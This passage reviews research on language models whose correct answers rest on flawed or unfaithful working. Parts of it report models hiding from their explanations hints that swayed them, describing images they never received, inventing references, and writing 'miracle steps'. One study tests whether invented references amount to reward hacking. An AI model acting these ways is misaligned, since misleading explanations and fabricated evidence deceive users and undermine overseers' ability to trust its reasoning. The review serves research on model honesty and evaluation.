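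| Training | Choice of final solution | Wrong answers | Flawed-support rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
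| Imitation | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Reward from a reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |

The low end of each range includes only errors that both raters marked, and the high end includes errors that either rater marked. The first two versions got almost the same number of answers right, but the one rewarded for answers gave flawed working for nearly twice as many of them. Joint accuracy was about 61% for that version and 69% for the imitator. The ranges overlap a lot, though, because the raters often disagreed.

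These figures suggest that good worked examples lower the rate, but they don't show that rewarding answers made the working worse. Nobody rated the five-example model's working before its training, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 19.8%. The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is the imitator, whose rate went from 11.4% to 12.1% after it was rewarded for answers, and that change was not statistically significant.

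Some of the flaws were also easy to repair. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to find how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12. Both multiplications are correct, so only the quoted statement needs fixing.

The reward model in the last row of the table was trained only on whether final answers were right. Surprisingly, its scores for individual steps agreed with human labels of those steps 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer-based labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Using its scores as the reward, instead of whether the final answer was right, cut the flawed-support rate from 12.4% to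 5.5%.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in newer models. Models rewarded only for their overall verdict on a solution also got better at finding its first wrong step. The gains were smaller and less consistent on records of agents' actions than in mathematics, because an agent can fail by leaving something out, which leaves no single wrong step to find. Uesato and colleagues had warned that mathematics might be a favourable case, since a wrong step there usually makes the answer wrong.

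### Problems whose working a program can check

Human raters disagree, and model judges make the mistakes described in the previous section. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided both issues in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using synthetic word problems whose working a program can check step by step. They trained models of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to imitate valid working with no unnecessary steps.

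One of their problems says that each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut), and each marsh has three more manatees than that. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference solution is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
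w &= 18 && \text{(ilea per manatee)}\\
A &= 3 + w = 21 && \text{(manatees per marsh)}\\
Q &= A = 21 && \text{(salivary glands per manatee)}\\
m &= Q + w = 39 \equiv 16 && \text{(organs per manatee)}\\
z &= A \times m = 336 \equiv 14 && \text{(organs per marsh)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The program checks that the working defines each quantity before using it, uses the quantities the problem specifies for each step, gets the arithmetic right, and ends with the quantity asked for. If the fourth line read *A* + *w*, the working would fail, even though *A* and *Q* are both 21.

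The program is stricter than it needs to be here, because the problem states that *Q* equals *A*, so substituting one for the other is legitimate. In other cases the program correctly rejects a step. One trace should have added 7 to the number of an owl's organs but added it to the number of the owl's cells, and the answer was still correct because both numbers were zero.

The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations and then attempted longer ones:

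| Operations | Correct answers, of 4,096 | With invalid working | Flawed-support rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% | 77.0% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% | 68.1% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% | 53.2% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% | 39.7% |

As the number of operations increased from 15 to 23, sound solutions became rarer, and correct answers with invalid working rose from 0.5% to 18.3% of all attempts. Doubling the length of training barely changed these results.

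Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 366 had faults visible in the trace itself, and nearly all of these were traces the program could not parse. The other 384 passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only when compared with the problem, so a reader who didn't check where the numbers came from would have accepted them.

Some of these flaws were minor. In 234 of the 384, the model used the wrong quantity but still had the right value. Leaving those out lowers the rate from 31.6% to 21.7%. In another 143, or 6.0% of the correct answers, a step produced a wrong value that didn't affect the answer, usually because the model later multiplied it by zero. Zeros are common in these problems (about 15% of the answers are zero), so a wrong value is more likely to leave the answer unchanged than it would be in ordinary arithmetic. The unparseable traces are harder to grade. One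 published example failed because it used a capital *U* where it had defined a small *u*.

### Working from the wrong problem

In a second experiment, Puduppully and colleagues paired each training problem with the working for an unrelated problem. The resulting model still correctly answered 82% of problems of lengths seen in training, but its working was never valid. One problem implied that a shark has 11 bones. When asked for that number, the model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then answered 11.

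A model trained to give only the answer scored slightly higher, at 87.6%, so the borrowed working did not improve accuracy. Many of these problems are short enough for the network to solve without writing out any steps. The model with borrowed working solved every four-operation problem but only about 20% of those with 15 operations. Answering zero every time would score about 15% on those longer problems.

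However, garbled working can still be useful. The researchers also scrambled the text in roughly the first 30% of each training solution's sentences. No trace from the model trained on these solutions passed the check, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no working. The scrambled text still contained the numbers, and the later steps were intact.

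None of these models received a reward for correct answers. The main one was trained only on valid working and still produced invalid traces when the problems were long enough. Flawed support in a model rewarded for correct answers is therefore not enough to show that the reward caused the flaws.

### The case that rewarding answers improves the working

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers makes a model's working sounder. They were responding to a puzzling result on pass@K, which is the pass@N measure above with K attempts per problem. Models trained this way do better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up when K is large. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions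 it could already find.

Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were luck. Pass@K counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts reaches the right answer, so they proposed CoT-Pass@K, which also requires that attempt's working to be correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with rewards for correct answers. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, the base model caught up under pass@K but stayed well behind under CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained version showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

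The judge was a model with 8 billion parameters, which read each solution several times. With so many attempts, even a few mistakes by the judge can matter. If it wrongly passes 3% of lucky solutions and a problem has 50 of them, there is a 78% chance that at least one gets through. But such mistakes should mostly help the base model, which had more lucky solutions, so they don't explain the gap. A more serious possibility is that the judge preferred the trained model's writing style. Judges also overlooked altered numbers in the earlier test, which is another reason for caution.

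Wen and colleagues also offer a proof. Let *p* be the share of solutions with sound working, α the chance that sound working leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound working does. The training method compares each solution's reward with the average for its group and divides by the standard deviation, σ. The average score is then

$$
\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad
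\text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.
$$

Training favours sound working on average as long as sound working is more likely than unsound working to lead to a right answer (α > β). That assumption is usually reasonable. On the hardest problems in Puduppully and colleagues' study, 94% of valid traces led to right answers, compared with 32% of invalid ones. Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a model has a bias that happens to produce the right answer, and training may then reinforce the bias.

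The proof predicts that sound working will become more common, but this can happen without any fall in the flawed-support rate among correct answers. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, 40 with sound working and 60 without. If 36 of the sound solutions and 12 of the unsound ones reach the right answer, the flawed-support rate is 12 out of 48, or 25%. Now suppose training eliminates the wrong answers and makes all the right ones more common in equal proportion. Out of every 100 solutions, 75 are now sound and 25 unsound. Sound working has risen from 40% to 75% of all solutions and joint accuracy has more than doubled, but the flawed-support rate is still 25%.

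Training can change the share of correct answers that have sound working, because a model doesn't learn each problem separately. A sound method earns rewards on many problems, while a coincidence may work on only one. When Wen and colleagues trained a model, this share rose from the first steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed working. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the soundness of the working behind correct answers.

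### Miracle steps

Mang and colleagues start from the flaws that remain. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for correct answers and had four annotators read its solutions to 170 competition problems. The annotators sorted the flaws behind correct answers into six types:

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
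| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the right result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the maximum | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

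The most common type of flaw is among the mildest, since a missing check for zero can often be fixed in one line. Miracle steps are much worse, because the working gives no reason to believe the answer.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model's working had contained miracle steps, and for 63% of those where it had contained other types of flaw. They think the model had memorised many of the answers during its original training and jumped to them when its derivation failed.

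The model clearly had some access to the answers, since 64 random guesses on an AIME problem would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. But having the right answer among 64 candidates is a weak form of recall. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a good estimate than a memory. The gap between 83% and 63% may also be based on very few problems, because the annotators found only 21 miracle steps. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as correlational.

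The problem also affects larger models. Annotators checked answers from GPT-5 and o4-mini to 32 problems, chosen because the small model's correct answers to them all had flawed working. They found flawed working in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the problems were selected this way, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems.

### Rewarding the working

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, and a small model learned to apply the schemes. They accept any valid method but require each step to follow from the one before.

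On AIME 2024, the model trained this way produced at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on answers. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer solutions contain more steps that can go wrong.

One geometry problem shows the change. A process reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up two units, then reflects it in the *y*-axis, and the task is to undo the process six times. The answer-trained model counted each of the three movements as a full process, so it undid the process only twice. It still got the right answer, because doing the process twice returns every point to where it started, as does doing it six times. The rubric-trained model proved that two repetitions return every point to its start, then miscalculated one point while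 checking its work.

Gemini also judged these results, which is a weakness because it had written the marking schemes. It wrongly flagged 93 of 555 solutions that people had judged sound. The counts by type also leave out flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the scheme. Training on those marks could increase the share of a model's flawed solutions that get full marks and go uncounted, so the fall in miracle steps may be exaggerated.

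The human labels collected to test Gemini show a smaller improvement. People found flaws in 152 of 403 solutions with correct answers from the answer-trained model (37.7%) and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one (33.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. If each model wrote four solutions to each of the 170 problems, joint accuracy (the share of solutions with a correct answer and no flaws found) rose from about 37% to 45%. That gain would come mostly from the rubric-trained model getting more answers right.

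### How both results can be right

Wen and colleagues compare a model before and after it is rewarded for answers, while Mang and colleagues compare two rewards and have no figures for the untrained model. Rewarding answers could improve the working and still leave much of it flawed, as Wen and colleagues' training run suggests.

Whether the model needs its working to get the answer probably matters too. If it does, rewarding the answer also indirectly rewards the steps that lead to it. But if the model can recall or guess the answer, the working can contain almost anything without affecting the reward. That would fit Wen and colleagues' clear gains on AIME 2025, which came out after their base model's training data ended. It would also fit Mang and colleagues' miracle steps on problems whose answers the model could often produce unaided.

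Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure how much the model's final answer depends on its working, they cut the working short at different points. They also tested whether another model, given the working with the answer removed, reaches the same answer with and without seeing the question.

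Dependence on the working fell for 19 of the 40 tasks, and the second measure fell for 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about five points better than one trained to reason first. Where either was high, the model trained to reason first did 18 points better.

This supports the idea that rewarding correct answers shapes the working mainly when the model depends on the working to reach the answer. But neither measure tests whether the working is valid. False working can lead another model to the same answer, and a terse but valid derivation can fail because it doesn't repeat the facts in the question.

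The decline could also be avoided. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on worked solutions from a stronger model. With 64 examples, the second measure was about 0.65 at the end of the reward training, compared with less than 0.1 without them. Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both, without clearly reducing accuracy. Uesato and colleagues' imitator had also benefited from being shown good solutions first.

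Rewarding sound working can improve the answers too. In *PRIME* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 41.7% accuracy when the reward also required consistent working, up from 37.1% when it depended on answers alone. The same approach can be used for questions with images. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that misread two facing south poles of magnets as a north and a south, concluded that they attract each other, and still chose the right option. A reward for the answer alone would have given this solution full credit, but a reviewing step caught the mistake and gave it a negative score.

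The model may then learn to write whatever working the judge scores highly. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that scores for individual steps can reward working that is fluent but wrong. Its method keeps the final answer as the main test and uses the step scores only to compare solutions. This limits the reward for persuasive working that leads to a wrong answer, but it offers less protection when the answer is right and the judge has missed a flaw in the working.

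## Experiments that remove the evidence or trace the computation

Researchers change what the model receives and see whether its answer changes, because grading its description of an X-ray can't show whether the answer came from the X-ray. In the simplest version, called an evidence-removal test, they repeat the question without the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to leading models with no image attached. On average, the models described details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described missing images without expressing doubt 90% to 100%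 of the time.

A later paper, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026), reports similar rates. The 14 models it tested gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence 57% to 75% of the time. A filter that checks whether the image matches the question cut the rate to 7.5%.

### How much accuracy survives without the image

Asadi and colleagues tested how often four models answer correctly without seeing the images, using six standard benchmarks that they ran with and without them. Their "mirage score" is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with images. Each model's average score was between 70% and 80%. Scores ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top.

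Some of the paper's counts don't fit its claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the extra accuracy that images added. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions correctly without images (32.1%) and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. Its accuracy without images was 47% of its accuracy with them on this benchmark and 49% on a set of expert medical questions, but the claim requires more than 50%. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ratios on these two benchmarks are between 67% and 75%. The counts may come from a different run.

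The ratio is easy to misread. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right with the images and 60% without them. The ratio is 60/80, or 75%. But random guessing would get 25% right, and subtracting that from both scores gives

$$\frac{60-25}{80-25}=\frac{35}{55}\approx 64\%.$$

Neither figure is the share of with-image answers for which the model did not use the image. Out of 100 questions, the model gets 80 right with images and 60 right without them, but the 60 need not all be among the 80. The overlap could be from 40 to 60 questions, so between 50% and 75% of its correct with-image answers would also be right without the image.

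Even on questions that a model can answer without the image, it may have used the image when it had one. A doctor who can guess pneumonia from the case history will still look at the X-ray. One model might examine every image and rely on the text alone only when there is no image, while another examines the image only when the text leaves it unsure. Both could score 80% with images and 60% without them, although the first never ignored an image.

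The ratio can also overstate how much a model depends on images. A model that refuses to answer without an image scores zero in that condition, even if it makes little use of the images it receives.

### Medical questions without their images

Refusals make a large difference in practice. The table compares GPT-4o with a newer model in three studies from 2025.

| Questions | Newer model, with and without images | GPT-4o, with and without images |
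|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, 743 questions | GPT-5: 80.9%, 67.6% | 66.9%, 37.3% |
| *JAMA* cases, 1,141 questions | GPT-5: 86.6%, 82.9% | 69.9%, 68.9% |
| 175 questions from the first set that need the image | GPT-5: 66.3%, 37.7% | 46.3%, 3.4% |
| Italian medical exam, 60 questions | GPT-5-mini: 88.0%, 79.5% | 83.2%, 55.3% |
| Japanese radiology board exam, 233 questions | o3: 72%, 67% | 52%, 48% |

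The first three rows come from *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft. They explain that GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions because it often refused to answer.

The Italian figures come from *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, in which Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced each image with a blank placeholder. They treat GPT-4o's drop of 27.9 points as the strongest evidence that any of their four models used the images, though they also say that the drop came largely from refusals. A refusal shows that the model noticed the image was missing, but it is only weak evidence of how the model uses an image when it has one.

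In the Japanese study, *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (2025), Hirano, Miki and colleagues told the models that there would be no images and required an answer anyway. Without the images, GPT-4o's score fell by only about four points.

The models that did answer sometimes invented all of their visual evidence. Felizzi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 a blank placeholder instead of a spinal MRI scan. It described seeing stacked vertebrae and the spinal cord from the side, and correctly identified the missing scan's plane as sagittal (the side view).

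On the 175 questions that clinicians agreed needed the image, GPT-5 answered 37.7% correctly without it, well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Gu and colleagues then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without images but rose to 90.9% with them, presumably because the new options were easy to rule out. So its success without images seems to have depended on the original set of options. It may have memorised some questions, since many are public, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together.

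On the Japanese exam, o3 got 168 questions right with images and 156 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). But the images could have affected many individual answers. Hirano and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which considers only the questions that a model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. A net gain of 12 with that p-value implies about 52 such questions, of which o3 got about 32 right only with images and about 20 right only without.

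That leaves about 136 questions that o3 got right both times, or 81% of its correct answers with images. The simple ratio of the two scores is 93%. Some of the 52 changes probably had nothing to do with the images, because o3 can give different answers to the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from the images, with a significant rise from 59% to 70%.

### Benchmarks that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, the model outscored every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

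The small model was never given an X-ray, but it was trained on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked. Its score shows that a model can predict many of the answers from the questions and options alone.

A common way to find such questions is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this misses some of them. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it has an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. That is plausible, but the new prompt also asked the model to give its reasons and may have made it more cautious in general. Either way, text-only scores in the Japanese study might have been higher if it hadn't mentioned the missing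 images.

B-Clean, a proposed remedy, tests each model without images and discards every question that at least one model gets right. It then compares the models on the remaining questions, with images. An optional step trains a text-only model to find additional guessable questions. Without that step, cleaning with three models removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks.

Much of that could be luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on

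$$1-0.8^3\approx 49\%$$

of the questions. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a five-option benchmark even if the text contained no clues at all. (Models tend to make similar guesses, which would lower this figure.) The same caution applies to a result in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), where at least one of five models answered 46.1% of questions correctly without the image. The gain from adding images is more informative there, and it ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across ten subject areas.

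Cleaning also leaves an unusual set of questions, because B-Clean keeps only those that all three models got wrong from the text alone. This favours questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, and a model that combines text and image will do worse on those than on a typical question that needs the image. On the microscopy benchmark, the three models' accuracy with images fell from 61.5–68.8% before cleaning to 15.4–23.2% after, about what guessing would achieve. Asadi and colleagues therefore treat the cleaned scores as relative. Even the ranking is uncertain, because the two changes of order they found depended on about five questions on one benchmark and ten on another.

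### Replacing one image with another

Replacing the image with another of the same kind avoids the problem of refusals. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question but substituted another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. For questions about whether a finding is present, the last two columns give shares of the originally correct answers.

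| Model | Accuracy | Unchanged when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed when the correct answer was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% |

If a model's answers don't depend on what the X-ray shows, the last two columns should add up to about 100%. They do for LLaVA-Med, which said yes to everything, and for Mistral, which changed its answers about equally often after either kind of swap. The totals for the other three are between 123% and 131%, so those models used the images.

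Those three models kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. In some of these cases, they may have misread the new X-ray rather than ignored it. They also changed about a quarter of their answers when the correct answer stayed the same, which suggests that they often misread X-rays.

Removing the X-ray would have been a poor test of these models. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the same three models gave only "no" answers to questions about whether a finding was present. Their accuracy then depended only on how many of those questions had "no" as the correct answer.

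Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the study's eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. On a second set of 80 cases, all of which contained the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always saying yes, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. Outscoring radiologists is therefore weak evidence of skill on a benchmark where a fixed answer can do the same.

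The researchers also blacked out the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three models that used the images changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of their correct answers. Of the two radiologists who took the same test on 100 cases, one changed 38% of his correct answers and the other 13%. They could often judge from the rest of the image, as instructed. An answer that stays the same when the marked region is hidden may therefore still be based on the X-ray.

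Gu and colleagues made a similar swap in 40 quiz questions, choosing new images that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign of brittle shortcuts, but it is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. If GPT-5 had ignored them and repeated its original answers, it would have scored at most 16.7%, because every answer that had been correct was now wrong. It must therefore have switched to the new correct answer on at least 35% of the questions.

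Older models often missed much cruder mismatches. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) paired 203 orthopaedic case histories with images of the wrong part of the body, such as a knee injury with a shoulder scan, and asked for a diagnosis without mentioning the mismatch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected it in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 8.8%.

### Looking inside the model

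None of these experiments can settle whether a particular correct answer came from the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) searched the internal activations of two open models for signs that the model had ignored the image. They labelled a response mirage-like if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it said it needed the image. These labels were a proxy for whether the model had ignored the image when it was present.

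A simple probe of the models' activations could partly distinguish the two kinds of response. Given one response at a time from closely matched pairs, it was right 72% of the time for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. Probes that used the difference between the two responses in a pair reached 92% and 77%. But the labels have the same weakness as the removal test, because a model that describes an image accurately might give much the same description without it.

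Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that a model can answer without using the image in two ways. It may infer the answer from the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. Rewriting the questions to remove clues would help only with the first. They say this hypothesis still needs causal tests.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran broadly similar causal tests on text in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced one another on the way to an answer, then checked the trace by altering the same features in the original model. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing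 the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento.

They used the same method to study how the model adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

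That explanation is unfaithful, but it is perfectly good support, because the schoolbook method does prove that 36 + 59 = 95.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published cases from these successes. The addition example therefore shows that a sound explanation can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens.

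### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can measure unfaithfulness on a larger scale by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They ask each question twice, once without a hint and once with one that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

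A model might answer B, then switch to C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. It might give a valid argument for C without mentioning the professor. If C is correct, the argument is sound support, even though the model probably wouldn't have chosen C without the hint. The argument may also have contributed to the answer, because the hint could have led the model to reconsider C and find good reasons for it.

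In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the hinted runs if each model answered every question once with each hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their changed answers. Young set out to extend an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

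These rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance (kappa of 0.06).

The acknowledgement rate depends even more on which text is searched. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that final answers are shorter and leave out much of the thinking. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

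Young's rates cover all answers that a hint changed, whether or not they were correct, and the rates for correct and incorrect answers could differ greatly. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. If other models behave similarly, they leave out hints most often when the hint has led them to the right answer.

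## References written from memory

A model that can't search has to write its references from what it learned in training, and it often invents them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, blanked out one reference in each, and asked the models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that the researchers could not find in any of four large indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

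The rate of invented references across all requests ranged from 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model, to 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 refused 52.1% of requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely refused and invented 13.0%.

The test may be harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the researchers had removed a published but invented reference, so there may be no obvious real paper to cite. High rates are not new, though. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

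These figures measure how often references are invented, out of all references or responses, whether or not the claim in the text is true, so none of them is a flawed-support rate.

### Grades of error

A bad reference can have at least four different faults:

- *The work does not exist.* The reader has nothing to check.
- *A real title appears with another work's authors.* The reader may find a paper, but no paper matches the whole reference.
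- *A real work has the wrong year or journal.* The reader can usually still find it, so the support survives.
- *A real work does not support the claim.* Every detail may be correct, and only someone who reads the work will notice.

Some references are only partly correct. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Topaz and colleagues counted such cases as partial matches.

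Even when a reference named a real paper and included an identifier that led to it, other details were often wrong. The journal was right in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically, the first author was correct and the model had made up the rest. Only 14.9% of all responses were right in every field. The error rate for the same responses is about 55% if only non-existent works count as errors, and about 83% if any wrong detail counts.

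The choice of grade also changes how models compare. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real, traceable paper about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of responses, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

Some kinds of source are much easier for models to cite without inventing them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked whether the sections of Thai statutes that 33 models cited from memory exist. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, invented 53.0% of its citations. Statutes are a limited set of heavily quoted texts, and their sections are numbered in order, so a wrong guess within a long code will usually match a section that exists. About 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and only 18% gave a real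 law a false section number.

A model can pass this test and still cite the wrong law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the sections the models cited with those the court relied on, scoring 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The large providers' models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 when citing from memory.

### Does training encourage invented references?

Naboulsi tested whether invented references are a form of reward hacking, where a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If raters prefer answers that look well sourced but don't check the sources, training on their preferences could teach a model to invent them.

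The study followed three families of open models through four stages: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, one trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. Each of the twelve versions answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no real source. Before collecting any answers, Naboulsi registered the prediction that, as training progressed, invention would rise most steeply for the obscure works.

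Invented references became much more common, but not in the predicted pattern. On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with an invented reference rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions, and the rise on well-known works was not significantly different. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, and the predicted pattern still did not appear.

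Asking for at least two citations raised the share of the trained models' answers with at least one invented reference from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources gave about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. Some of the rest comes from the larger number of references, since one invented reference is enough to fail an answer.

Base models are a poor baseline for judging how carefully models handle sources, because they seldom cite anything. One base model included a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its final version. Asking for citations lowered the rate of invented references in the three original base models, but raised it from 47.8% to 71.7% in a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B.

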